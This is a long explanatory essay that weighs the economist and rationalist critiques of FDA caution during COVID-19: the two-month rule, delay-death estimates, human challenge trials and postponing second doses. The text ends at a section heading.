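# COVID-19 vaccine delays, challenge trials and dose stretching: the rationalist and economist critique

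## How COVID-19 vaccines were tested and authorized, and whether the FDA was slow

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, a loose group of economists, bloggers and bioethicists argued that health authorities' caution was causing deaths. They wanted researchers to infect consenting volunteers to test vaccines sooner, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize vaccines faster, and the scarce early doses to reach more people.

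Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, had criticized the FDA for years before the pandemic. His colleague Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with him, pressed public-health experts to say how fast approval should be. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community (an online circle focused on reasoning carefully about evidence), wrote long, ongoing reviews of pandemic data and policy. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit founded in 2020, signed up people willing to be infected with the virus for research. Much of their case rests on the idea of an "invisible graveyard", which *The Death Toll of Delay* (2021) traces to Tabarrok in 2015. When a useful treatment comes late, people die who would have lived, and nobody can identify them.

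New vaccines are tested in people in three phases. The FDA (2020) briefing document describes the tests of the first COVID-19 vaccine the agency authorized, from the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. In phase 1, the companies tried several doses of two candidates on small groups of healthy adults, giving twelve people the vaccine and three a placebo at each dose. In phase 2, they checked side effects and immune response in 360 volunteers. Phase 3 was larger and took longer. About 44,000 people received either the vaccine or salt water and went back to ordinary life, and researchers counted who fell ill. They found 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy (the percentage by which a vaccine cuts cases) of 95 percent.

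Full approval required longer follow-up than people wanted to wait for in 2020, so the companies asked for emergency use authorization, which is temporary. The law lets the FDA grant it if the agency can reasonably believe that a product may be effective, the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and no adequate approved alternative exists. For COVID-19 vaccines, the agency also asked for a phase 3 trial showing at least 50 percent efficacy.

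Phase 3 trials began on 27 July 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced their first results on 9 November and applied to the FDA for authorization on 20 November, according to the FDA's document, though some critics give the date as the 22nd. Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December. The FDA's outside advisers met on 10 December, and the agency authorized it the next day.

### The two-month rule

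On 6 October 2020 the FDA published its terms for an emergency authorization. Companies had to follow their phase 3 volunteers for a median of two months after the last injection, so at least half the volunteers had to be two months past it. The agency also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group before a company applied (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020).

*Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), written by two officials in the FDA's vaccine office, gave the agency's reasons for wanting two months of follow-up. Harms plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and examine them. According to *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020), the illnesses that concerned Peter Marks, who headed the FDA center that reviews vaccines, included Guillain-Barré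 syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyze, and inflammation of the spinal cord. Some early antibodies also peak two to four weeks after vaccination, so analyzing a trial too soon could overstate the efficacy of a vaccine whose protection was about to fade. Two months was already a compromise, since the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full license. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing.

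In December 2020, Marty Makary, a Johns Hopkins professor who became FDA commissioner in 2025, attacked the rule in The Dispatch's *FDA Career Staff Are Delaying the Vaccine As Thousands of Americans Die*. He argued that phases 1 and 2 exist to establish safety and that volunteers injected in the summer had already supplied months of data. He also called the rule a break with decades of practice, but that charge is weak because nobody had ever used an emergency authorization to give a new vaccine to millions of healthy people.

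His complaint about safety looks better in hindsight. The two months of follow-up found nothing that prevented authorization. The serious harm that doctors later linked to these vaccines was inflammation of the heart muscle, which CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal* describes as rare, usually mild and occasionally fatal. It was too uncommon for a trial with some 19,000 vaccinated people to detect reliably, even with the extra weeks. But nobody could have known in September 2020 that the follow-up would find no reason to withhold authorization.

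President Trump had promised a vaccine by the presidential election of 3 November, but none could meet the rule in time. Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues (2020) reported that Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, angrily told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, that the White House would not approve the guidance. The White House then held it for weeks. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a congressional panel that later investigated the dispute, found that the FDA got around the delay by putting its advice to companies in an appendix to briefing papers. Meadows called Hahn the same day to approve the formal version.

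Another change pushed Pfizer's announcement past the election. Under the original plan, an independent board would review the data once 32 volunteers had caught COVID-19, and Pfizer and BioNTech would announce success if fewer than six of them had received the vaccine. Outside experts had complained that 32 cases were too few for a product meant for billions of people. STAT's *Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective* (2020) reports that the companies decided in late October to drop that review, and after talks with the FDA they settled on a first review at 62 cases. During the talks, their laboratory stopped testing volunteers' swabs and stored them. Testing resumed on 4 November, the day after the vote, and found 94 cases.

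Prasad and Haslam (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccines*, think the change was a mistake. They argue that 32 cases would have been persuasive, because an analysis with fewer cases needs a more lopsided split to pass, and that changing a plan midway invites the suspicion a fixed plan is meant to prevent. They have a point, since the final split of 8 to 162 suggests that only one or two of the first 32 cases would have been in vaccinated people. The October analysis would almost certainly have succeeded.

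An October look at the data would probably not have brought the vaccine any sooner. Pfizer expected to reach the two-month mark only in the third week of November, whatever the efficacy data showed, and it still waited eleven days after its 9 November announcement before applying. Once the two-month rule was in place, dropping the look mainly meant that the public missed some good news in October.

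### Three weeks of review

Makary also criticized the time the FDA took between application and authorization. He wrote that the trial data were small and simple enough to review in 24 to 48 hours, and that the agency should have read the manufacturing records months earlier. European regulators evaluated data as they came in, while the FDA, by his account, stopped work for the four days of Thanksgiving. He estimated that about 27,000 Americans would die while the application was pending.

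The FDA disputed that it was slow. Cowen sided with Makary in Marginal Revolution's *How badly has the FDA been lagging?*, but the post also quotes the other side. Marks said that his staff were "eating turkey sandwiches on Thanksgiving while reviewing documents", and four members of the advisory panel told STAT that the agency should not try to go faster. Cowen thought that an agency that boasts of working five or ten times faster than usual is unlikely to have procedures built for speed.

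Britain is the natural comparison, and its regulators finished only nine days before the FDA. Commentators at the time, such as Townhall (2020), said this was because the British rely more on the companies' own analysis, while the FDA insists on checking it again. If Britain shows how quickly a competent regulator could work, the FDA's review delayed authorization by about a week. No comparable regulator finished in 48 hours, so the idea that the FDA could have done so is a guess.

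Makary's figure of 27,000 is also a count of everyone who would die during the wait. A dose given that same week could have saved almost none of them, because protection takes time to build. Tabarrok had an answer to this objection.

### The arithmetic of delay

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* argues that a slow rollout spreads the deaths caused by a delay over more days but doesn't reduce their number. In its example, 2,000 people die each day without a vaccine. If a vaccine could protect everyone at once, a one-day delay would lead to 2,000 more deaths. If only half the population could get it on the first day and the rest on the second, it would save 1,000 people on day one and 2,000 on each later day. With a one-day delay, it would save nobody on day one, 1,000 on day two and 2,000 on each day after that. The delay would lead to 1,000 more deaths on each of the first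 two days, again 2,000 in total.

In general, let d be the number of daily deaths without a vaccine, v the share of those deaths that the finished campaign prevents, and t the delay in days. The curve of protection rises from zero to v over weeks or months. Delay slides the whole curve t days to the right, and the area between the old curve and the new one is v × t, whatever the curve's shape. The loss is therefore

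d × v × t.

The lag before protection sets in also cancels out, because it shifts both curves equally. With 2,000 deaths a day and a campaign that prevents 70 percent of them, the formula gives 29,400 lives lost to a 21-day delay.

It needs two things to hold. One is that d stays constant, or at least that the pandemic is far from over when the rollout finishes. If deaths fall by themselves, because the winter ends or because many people have already been infected, then the right figure for d is the average over the days on which people get their doses, and the toll on the day the FDA is deliberating can be much too high. Suppose 3,000 people a day are dying when a campaign starts and 500 would be dying without it by the end. With doses spread evenly, d is about 1,750. Speed of rollout matters after all in that case, since a slow campaign reaches most people when there is less left to prevent.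 (Giving the oldest people the first doses pulls the other way, because it packs much of the benefit into the early weeks.)

The argument also requires that authorization set the pace of vaccination. If factories fill vials at a fixed rate whatever the FDA does, earlier authorization releases the existing stock sooner, but later doses go out on the same dates as they would have anyway, so only the first part of the curve moves. Pink Sheet's *The Absurd COVID-19 Vaccine Regulatory Race* made this objection when it argued that sufficient supply was a more important milestone than the date of authorization. Tabarrok conceded that delay does less harm if waiting speeds up the rollout, but he doubted that it did, because companies learn by doing.

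Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?* distinguishes between processes that run on economic time and those that run on calendar time. A shop restocks when customers empty the shelf, whatever the month, but snow depends on the season. If vaccination ran purely on economic time, moving the advisers' meeting from 10 December to 10 January would have delayed the whole recovery by a month. At 2,000 deaths a day for 30 days, that would have meant 60,000 more deaths. Processes that run on calendar time could make delay less harmful or more harmful. If manufacturers were producing freezers on their own schedule, a later rollout would have been better equipped, and delay would have done less harm. But winter also comes on its own schedule, and delay means fewer doses before the worst months, when they do the most good. Cowen judged that the harm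 from delay was very probably high, and he called his sketch a starting point.

### How many lives

Maxwell Tabarrok, on his blog Maximum Progress, made the critics' most detailed estimate of how many American lives would have been saved if the same rollout had started earlier. He calculated it in two ways.

| Start of rollout | Lives saved, linear method | Lives saved, epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
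| Mid-November 2020 | 17,000 | 112,000 |
| Early November | 34,000 | 163,000 |
| October | 63,000 | 228,000 |
| September | 97,000 | 291,000 |
| August | 130,000 | 350,000 |

For the linear method, he scaled down the actual deaths in each week. Government data showed unvaccinated people dying at about 16.6 times the rate of vaccinated people, so full vaccination would prevent roughly 94 percent of deaths. He shifted the actual vaccination curve earlier by some number of weeks, calculated what additional share of people would have had two doses in each week, and subtracted 94 percent of that share of the week's deaths.

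The other method uses an epidemic model by the economist Andrew Atkeson, which moves people between three groups: susceptible, infectious, and recovered or dead. Vaccination takes people out of the susceptible group, so each infection it prevents also prevents the infections that would have followed. The linear method doesn't count those later infections. This explains why the two estimates differ most, by more than sixfold, for the shortest head start. A few weeks' lead just before the winter wave stops chains of infection while they are multiplying. Atkeson's model also assumes that people relax their precautions when deaths fall, which offsets part of the gain.

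Maxwell Tabarrok calls the linear figures a lower bound, but that holds only if the whole curve could have moved. Both methods assume that factories, freezers and clinics would have delivered the same doses on the same schedule, just earlier. His August scenario also requires human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, because no ordinary phase 3 trial could have finished by then. As evidence of capacity, he notes that officials had 6.4 million Pfizer doses ready to release in December and that glassmakers could supply vials for billions. This makes it quite believable that the first shipments could have gone out a few weeks earlier, but it is much weaker evidence that tens of millions of doses could have followed on the same earlier schedule.

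A writer at Econlib went further and imagined Moderna selling its vaccine from April 2020, which might have ended the pandemic with 240,000 fewer deaths. Maxwell Tabarrok argues against this because mass-producing candidates before anyone knew which ones worked would have wasted scarce inputs on ineffective ones and given people false confidence.

Garett Jones, another George Mason economist, claimed that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. The journalist Brendan Borrell responded in a January 2022 Atlantic article, excerpted in Hot Air and in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* Borrell wrote that the 100,000 figure depends on a delay of six to eight weeks and a rollout at the end of October. He thought the FDA could have shortened its review by a week at most. Without the two-month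 rule, he wrote, Pfizer might have applied before the election and started vaccinating in the third week of November, so the rule delayed vaccination by "about two to three weeks at most". Mark McClellan, a former head of the FDA, had predicted a similar timeline, according to FlaglerLive. He expected a review of several weeks to a month, and a vaccine in late 2020 even if results came in October.

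Borrell also doubted that there were many doses to ship. At the end of September, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, expected hundreds of thousands of doses in October and a few million in November, but production then fell behind. This is hard to reconcile with Alex Tabarrok's statement that millions of doses were ready in late October.

The two sides are closer than their totals suggest, because they disagree mostly about the length of the delay. Jones's figure of 84,000 to 112,000 deaths assumes a delay of six to eight weeks at 2,000 deaths a day, with every death preventable. The same formula with Borrell's two to three weeks gives 28,000 to 42,000.

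Even a limited number of early doses could have saved many lives. Borrell himself notes that about 5,000 of the country's 1.4 million nursing-home residents were dying each week in early December. A few million doses would have covered them all, and vaccinating that group alone two or three weeks earlier might have saved roughly 10,000 people, or at most 15,000. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, had wanted the companies to offer these residents the vaccine before authorization through a compassionate use program, which would have left the trials and the two-month rule intact, but this didn't happen. An estimate that the rule itself led to deaths in the low tens of thousands is easier to defend than an estimate of 100,000.

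### The case for visible rigor

The FDA's defenders answer that speed was useful only if people took the vaccine. Prasad and Haslam note that in September 2020, 78 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that moving too fast was a greater risk than moving too slowly. That worry had some basis. The FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 in the spring and revoked the authorization in June. In August, at a White House press conference, Hahn overstated the evidence for treating COVID-19 with blood plasma from recovered patients, and had to apologize. So when the White House tried to loosen the two-month rule, Hahn objected that any change would become public and "further reduce vaccine confidence". Krause and Gruber warned more bluntly that a shorter follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization.

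Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, agreed that politics had slowed the FDA but was less sure that this excused it. Sandman (2020) wrote that the agency had deliberately moved slowly, largely because of polarization, and that he had held back a column saying so before the election because he feared making things worse. Borrell objects to the trust argument on more practical grounds. Supply took about four months to catch up with demand, so enough people would have taken even a distrusted vaccine at first.

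In a September 2020 column carried by Jewish World Review, Cowen complained that nobody had calculated how fast vaccines should be approved. He pointed out that the Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists to work out the best monetary policy, and asked why public health had no equivalent.

One blogger tried. Said (2021), in *The FDA is 5X too worried about long term credibility*, looked at a later decision, whether to grant full approval in 2021 to vaccines already in use under emergency authorization. He supposed that approval a year earlier would raise vaccination by 15 percentage points among 300 million people, a gain of 45 million person-years of vaccination. Then he subtracted the damage to trust over the next ten years if a safety problem emerged:

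- no significant problem (85 percent likely): a net gain of 45 million person-years
- a moderate problem (14 percent): a net gain of 3 million
- a major problem (1 percent): a net loss of 20 million

The weighted average is a gain of 38 million person-years, which he estimates as about 80,000 lives. He concluded that delay would make sense only if the long-term risks were five times as large as he thought, though his own figures put the break-even point nearer seven times. His result depends mostly on the assumption, which he defends only briefly, that after bad news people would avoid the next vaccine almost as much whether the last one had full approval or only an emergency authorization.

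His method does not settle the case of December 2020, because earlier authorization would have saved weeks rather than a year. If authorization three weeks earlier had only released the 6.4 million doses in stock, the gain would have been under half a million person-years, far less than the loss of roughly 6.5 million from reduced trust, based on his figures. If the entire rollout had moved up by three weeks, the gain would have been about 11 million, more than the loss. Person-years are a poor measure when the first doses go to nursing homes, and the trust figures are guesses. Still, the result depends, as before, on whether authorization or supply was holding up the rollout.

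### AstraZeneca

Authorizing a third manufacturer's vaccine could have increased supply. Britain authorized the AstraZeneca-Oxford vaccine at the end of December 2020 and gave it to millions of people, but the FDA would not act without results from a trial in the United States. Sally Pipes, in Fortune (2021), called this "indefensible" for a vaccine that had prevented every hospitalization and death in its trials.

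AstraZeneca had not applied for FDA authorization. Tribble (2021), in *Why AstraZeneca and J&J’s vaccines are still on hold in the U.S.*, explains why its evidence troubled regulators. Some volunteers had mistakenly received the wrong dose, the company had pooled differently designed trials from Britain and Brazil, and there was so little data on people over 65 that Germany and France advised against giving them the vaccine. Makary asked why anyone should wait for another trial when its use in millions of Britons was already showing how it performed. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins raised the possibility of the FDA accepting European decisions as equivalent to its own. Cody Meissner, an FDA adviser, replied to the critics that the agency was "not the villain here".

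Later evidence on the AstraZeneca vaccine gave both sides some support. In the spring of 2021, European regulators linked it to rare and sometimes fatal blood clots, and several countries restricted it to older people. Older people were also the most likely to die of COVID-19, and for them the vaccine's benefit still far outweighed its risk. The FDA (2022) told Congress in January 2022 that it had authorized three COVID-19 vaccines. AstraZeneca's was not among them, and it never received authorization in the United States.

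## Infecting volunteers to test vaccines faster

Human challenge trials are faster than phase 3 trials because researchers infect the volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease by chance. Researchers had long done this with influenza and malaria. In March 2020, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed doing it for COVID-19 in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*.

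In their plan, doctors first give unvaccinated volunteers increasing doses of virus until they find one that infects most people without making them sicker than an ordinary infection would. Then about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 receive either a vaccine or a placebo, at random. Once the vaccine has had time to work, doctors expose everyone to the chosen dose and measure how much virus each person carries, how soon symptoms appear, or how many people become infected. Volunteers stay in isolation until they can no longer infect anyone, and they get priority for scarce treatments.

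Volunteers are exposed to the virus in small groups, one after another, so that doctors can stop early if the vaccine makes the disease worse. Some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had done this in infected animals.

If the vaccine works, a placebo-controlled safety study follows, with at least 3,000 vaccinated people, including the old and the chronically ill. A study of that size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. It would probably miss much rarer side effects.

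One hundred volunteers can be enough. Suppose 50 get the vaccine and 50 get a placebo. In the British study that eventually took place, 53 percent of the people exposed became infected. At that rate, the placebo group would produce about 26 cases within weeks. A vaccine as good as Pfizer's would leave one or two cases among the vaccinated. Even a vaccine that only halved infections would leave 13 cases against 26, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in a hundred trials. Pfizer's phase 3 trial needed about 44,000 people to collect 170 cases because fewer than one in a hundred of its unvaccinated volunteers fell ill.

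The small trial's estimate is less precise, though, because one case against 26 is consistent with an efficacy anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent. The trial also measures protection against infection in young people, while Pfizer's trial counted illness in a much broader group.

### 1Day Sooner

The proposal inspired 1Day Sooner, according to co-founder Josh Morrison. By mid-July 2020 the group had signed up more than 30,000 potential volunteers from 140 countries. It also organized an open letter to Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Scores of academics call for ‘human challenge’ trials of coronavirus vaccine* (2020), an article posted by Representative Seth Moulton's office, reports 125 signatories, including 15 Nobel laureates. Another 2,000 would-be volunteers signed. The signatories asked governments to start preparing immediately so that they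 could run a trial if needed. In April, 35 members of the House of Representatives had already asked regulators to consider challenge trials.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, gave 1Day Sooner $600,000 after supporting it in May (Open Philanthropy, 2020). The group also had a research team, whose findings were less encouraging than its campaign.

### Objections and replies

Doctors can cure malaria and cholera, so they can treat volunteers who become very ill in trials that infect them with those diseases. COVID-19 had no such treatment in 2020, as Jon Cohen, a reporter for the journal Science, pointed out in *Reporting COVID-19* (2020). Supporters replied that the risk to young, healthy people was small enough to accept. Their death rate was about 0.03 percent in early data from China. At that rate, infecting 100 of them would carry a 3 percent chance of at least one death.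 The open letter compared the risk for people in their twenties to that of donating a kidney, which doctors already allow.

Eyal and colleagues added that volunteers from places with heavy transmission would probably catch the virus anyway, so the trial might add little or no risk overall. This is the weakest part of their case, because if the trial brought a vaccine forward, many of those volunteers could have had the vaccine before they caught the virus. They are more convincing when they compare the volunteers to firefighters and kidney donors, because there they admit that the volunteers are taking a risk for other people.

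But firefighters know roughly what they are risking. Jeffrey Kahn, who directs the Johns Hopkins Berman Institute of Bioethics, said that too little was known about the virus's long-term effects to inform volunteers properly. "Voluntary agreement isn't enough for recruiting people into research," he wrote. Eyal and colleagues had proposed repeatedly testing whether volunteers understood the risks. Such tests can show that volunteers understand what doctors know, but they can't fill the gaps in that knowledge. A volunteer can still knowingly accept an uncertain danger, and Lipsitch compared the choice to joining the military or climbing Everest.

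Cohen also raised a scientific problem: even if everything went well in 18-to-25-year-olds, "what does the data mean for 80 year olds?" Eyal and colleagues planned to give the vaccine to older people in the safety study and compare their immune responses with those of protected young volunteers. This required knowing which immune responses indicate protection, and in 2020 nobody did. A challenge trial might have helped identify them. Without that knowledge, regulators would have had to rely on indirect evidence to approve a vaccine for the people most likely to die of COVID-19.

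Treatment Action Group (2020) and some thirty other community organizations, most of them working on HIV, also opposed challenge trials. They warned that an eagerness to put people at risk could deepen a mistrust of medicine rooted in past abuses, particularly of people of color. They called the evidence that challenge trials would save time "thin to non-existent". They allowed an exception only if the virus became too rare for ordinary trials to work.

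Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that the risk to volunteers is justified only if people get vaccinated, which depends on distribution and public acceptance. He cited a poll in which 20 percent of Americans, and 40 percent of Black respondents, planned to refuse a vaccine. He wanted governments to commit money for distribution before a trial began. His argument applies to any vaccine trial, but it is stronger when researchers deliberately infect people for the public's benefit.

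Economists tend to answer by counting lives on both sides. Some scientists had called even one volunteer's death unconscionable. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) reply in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* that it is equally unconscionable to let tens of thousands die by refusing to accept an informed person's consent. Their argument holds only if the trial would bring the vaccine sooner.

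1Day Sooner's own researchers doubted that infecting volunteers would speed up vaccine testing. In *Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*, Nguyen, Bakerlee and colleagues (2021) estimated in the spring of 2020 that a trial could take as little as two months, but that preparing for it would take eight months at maximum speed. A few specialized factories could make virus pure enough to give to people, and testing each batch usually took three to four months. The researchers allowed four months for the virus, including approval, and another four to find the dose.

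Finding the right dose of virus is slow because doctors have to watch each group before infecting the next. *Human challenge trials to assess the efficacy of currently approved COVID-19 vaccines* describes a plan from a World Health Organization advisory group. One to three people would get a low dose, then three to five more would get the same dose, then five to ten more. Doctors would try a dose ten times as large only after all three groups.

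Nguyen and colleagues concluded that challenge trials were unlikely to help any vaccine that had already reached phase 1. They still wanted preparations to begin immediately in case those vaccines failed. They also noted that the FDA had approved its first cholera vaccine based on challenge data and ordinary safety trials, so a vaccine could be licensed this way.

### What the NIH, Johnson & Johnson and Britain decided

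*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes how the NIH prepared for a challenge trial. In early March 2020, Matthew Memoli, who ran influenza challenge studies at the NIH, suggested preparing one for COVID-19. The idea surprised Anthony Fauci, who headed the agency's infectious-disease institute. In July Fauci asked Memoli to write a protocol, and in August the NIH hired a laboratory at Colorado State University to make the virus. Fauci called challenge trials a "Plan C or D", for use only if the virus stopped circulating widely. The laboratory finished the virus after the FDA had authorized the first vaccines, and the NIH never used it.

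Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July that they had no plans for challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson was further behind and feared that by the time it reached phase 3 there would be too few infections to test its vaccine, so it paid for a virus strain for challenge trials and prepared it with Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The strain wasn't ready in time to help, but the epidemic grew, and the company enrolled 45,000 people between September and December without major delays. The FDA authorized its vaccine in February 2021.

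Only Britain went ahead with challenge trials. By May 2020, Kate Bingham, who led the government's Vaccine Taskforce, had asked the respiratory researcher Garth Rapeport to explore the idea. Imperial College London and hVIVO, a company that runs challenge studies, worked through the spring and summer without knowing whether they would get permission or money. In October the government announced £33.6 million in funding.

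The researchers used national health records to estimate each applicant's risk. They set the limit at the risk of a healthy 30-year-old, who had a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying and a 1 in 4,902 chance of needing hospital care. At that limit, infecting 100 people would carry a 1 in 2,500 chance of a death, far below the 3 percent chance implied by the early Chinese data. Part of the drop came from better evidence, which supports having waited a few months before infecting anyone, but not waiting to make the virus.

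An independent ethics review lasted from December 2020 through February 2021, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Studies* (Rapeport, Smith and colleagues, 2021). By then Britain was already vaccinating people. Some scientists, including Collins, doubted that researchers would learn enough from the study to justify the risk, and the microbiologist John Moore blamed "vaccine nationalism". But besides a faster license, the British team hoped to learn how infection begins and to have a way of testing later vaccines.

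### What happened to the volunteers

On 6 March 2021 the British study began infecting volunteers aged 18 to 30 through drops in the nose. Nobody received a vaccine, since the aim was to find a dose of virus to use. Researchers infected 36 people but excluded two who turned out to have caught the virus before the experiment. Eighteen of the remaining 34 (53 percent) developed a lasting infection. One of them had no symptoms and the others had mild illness. Nobody needed oxygen or hospital care.

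The dose was a tenth of the starting dose in the World Health Organization group's plan. Christopher Chiu, who led the study, told National Geographic in *Young adults are volunteering to get COVID-19* that his team had expected to need at least ten times as much. The amount of virus in volunteers' noses and throats peaked about five days after exposure, according to *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*. The study also showed when rapid home tests were most reliable, which influenced how often British officials asked people to test.

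Almost all the infected volunteers lost their sense of smell. It had returned or greatly improved within six months, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026).

Infection may also have had a longer-lasting effect on cognition. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the volunteers' results on 11 computer tasks, taken before infection and for a year afterwards. After accounting for each person's earlier scores, the infected volunteers did slightly worse than those who had resisted infection, mostly on memory and planning, and the gap was still there after a year. None of the volunteers noticed lasting problems. The finding is tentative because the groups had only 18 and 16 people and the final difference only just reached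 statistical significance. It does support Kahn's point about unknown harms, because nobody could have described this risk to a volunteer in the summer of 2020.

The study went well, so it can't show what a death would have done to public trust.

### Challenge trials since 2021

The British method soon became harder to use because almost everyone had some immunity. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, gave the same early strain to 36 people who had already had COVID-19. They raised the dose to 10,000 times the original but couldn't produce a sustained infection in anyone. Yet 14 of the 36 later caught the Omicron variant in ordinary life. Researchers can't test a vaccine with a strain that infects nobody, so a useful challenge trial now needs a newer one.

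The British program has moved on to the Delta and Omicron variants (Wagstaffe, Ascough and Openshaw, 2025, *Human challenge models for vaccine development*). MusiCC, an international consortium funded by the European Union and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is developing challenge studies to help test new coronavirus vaccines. Singapore has started its first challenge study of any kind, using Delta. A lack of quarantine rooms, experience and clear rules hindered its researchers earlier in the pandemic, but they now have all three. Scientists are still publishing research on the original British samples, including *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a 2026 study of immune cells.

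At a symposium on dengue in Singapore in June 2025, experts including officials from the European Medicines Agency and Australia's medicines regulator said that challenge trials could not yet replace large field trials for dengue vaccines. They were open to seeing challenge data in an application alongside field results. Eyal and colleagues had proposed a larger role for challenge trials, though for a different disease and in an emergency.

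### Could a challenge trial have beaten phase 3?

Berry and colleagues used simulations to compare a challenge trial of 250 people with several kinds of phase 3 trial, all starting on 1 August 2020. The fastest phase 3 design let researchers check the data periodically and stop early. The challenge trial was delayed while researchers prepared the virus and the dose. The table gives their estimates of US deaths prevented, compared with having no vaccine, if the vaccine was 50 percent effective and 10 million people a day could get it.

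| Trial design | Spread stays low | Partial reopening | People grow more careful as deaths rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 with early stopping | 250 | 59,300 | 25,900 |
| Challenge, 30-day preparation | 1,200 | 75,300 | 34,400 |
| Challenge, 60-day preparation | 950 | 58,800 | 24,600 |
| Challenge, 90-day preparation | 750 | 45,400 | 17,600 |
| Challenge, 120-day preparation | 590 | 34,900 | 12,800 |

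When the virus is scarce, the challenge trial keeps its advantage even after four months of preparation, because the ordinary trial has to wait so long for infections. That advantage disappears at about 60 days of preparation if the virus spreads freely. In the actual epidemic, the virus did spread freely, and preparation took far longer than that.

The model's forecast for phase 3 was also too pessimistic. It put the license from the early-stopping trial between April and June 2021, partly because it included 120 days for paperwork and FDA review. The actual trials began five days before the model's start date and produced an authorization in December 2020.

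Nguyen and colleagues estimated that a challenge trial would take eight months to prepare and two months to run. To have an answer by 9 November 2020, when Pfizer announced its results, researchers would have had to start preparing in early January, just before Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Starting at the end of March, when Eyal and colleagues published their proposal, would have produced an answer at the end of January 2021.

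With hindsight, researchers could have gone faster. The first dose the British team tried infected about half the volunteers, so finding a dose might have taken one month instead of four. Researchers could have vaccinated other volunteers during that month. With four months to make the virus and one to expose people and watch them, the total would have fallen to six months. On that schedule, a start in early May would have produced a result at about the same time as Pfizer's trial, and a start in late March would have produced one in late September.

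But even if a challenge trial had established efficacy in September, the FDA's two-month safety rule would have delayed the vaccine beyond that month. A safety study of 3,000 people that opened on 27 July, the day the phase 3 trials began, would have finished in late October, after two weeks of enrollment, three weeks between doses and two months of follow-up. Pfizer reached the two-month mark in the third week of November. So even a challenge trial that started in March and went perfectly would have saved only about a month, unless the FDA had also relaxed its safety rule.

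Some critics hoped for a much larger speedup. One optimistic schedule has a challenge trial starting in April 2020, the earliest start Maxwell Tabarrok considered, taking two and a half months and leading to approval in August. If making the virus for the trial takes four months, someone would have had to order it in December 2019. Rosenheck's conclusion that challenge trials could hardly have sped up the first vaccines is much closer to the evidence.

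Rosenheck also grants that the critics were right about luck, since the first vaccines might have failed, or infections might have fallen too low to test them. The Zika epidemic, for example, had faded before researchers could run large vaccine trials. Making the virus in the spring of 2020 would have been a cheap precaution that did not commit anyone to infecting a volunteer. The NIH waited until August to hire a laboratory, which is the hardest part of its record to defend.

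Rosenheck suggests that a virus ready by the winter could also have been used to test whether smaller doses of vaccine still protected people. The companies' phase 3 trials had not answered that question, and it became urgent once vaccine was in short supply.

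## Delaying second doses and using smaller ones

When vaccination began in December 2020, supply was far short of demand. Pfizer's vaccine was given as two injections three weeks apart and Moderna's as two four weeks apart, the schedules used in their phase 3 trials. Critics suggested several ways to protect more people with the same supply, but journalists and social media users often confused these proposals with one another.

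One way to stretch supply was to stop holding doses in reserve. The Trump administration held back half the vaccine to guarantee second doses for people who had received a first. In January 2021, Joe Biden's team said it would ship nearly all of it. Econlib welcomed this as "first dose first", but the recommended gap between injections stayed the same.

Under a "first doses first" policy, everyone still gets two doses, but second doses wait until supply has grown. A separate idea was to give each person only one dose. In February 2021, The Dispatch's *Is Pfizer Recommending a Switch to a Single-Dose Policy?* corrected a popular tweet claiming that Pfizer wanted this. Two Canadian researchers had suggested postponing the second dose, and Pfizer had not changed its recommendation. Fractional dosing puts less vaccine in each injection.

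Suppose 100 doses arrive every three weeks. The table shows how many people have had at least one injection after each delivery.

| Policy | Week 0 | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold half in reserve, second dose at 3 weeks | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Release everything, second dose at 3 weeks | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Release everything, second dose at 12 weeks | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

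Releasing the doses held in reserve gives some people their first dose three weeks sooner. Postponing second doses doubles the number of people who have had a first dose by week 9. If deliveries never grew, the cautious policy of holding doses in reserve would have reached as many people by week 21, because the postponed second doses would then have to be given. Postponing second doses therefore works best when a shortage is severe but temporary.

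### The basic calculation

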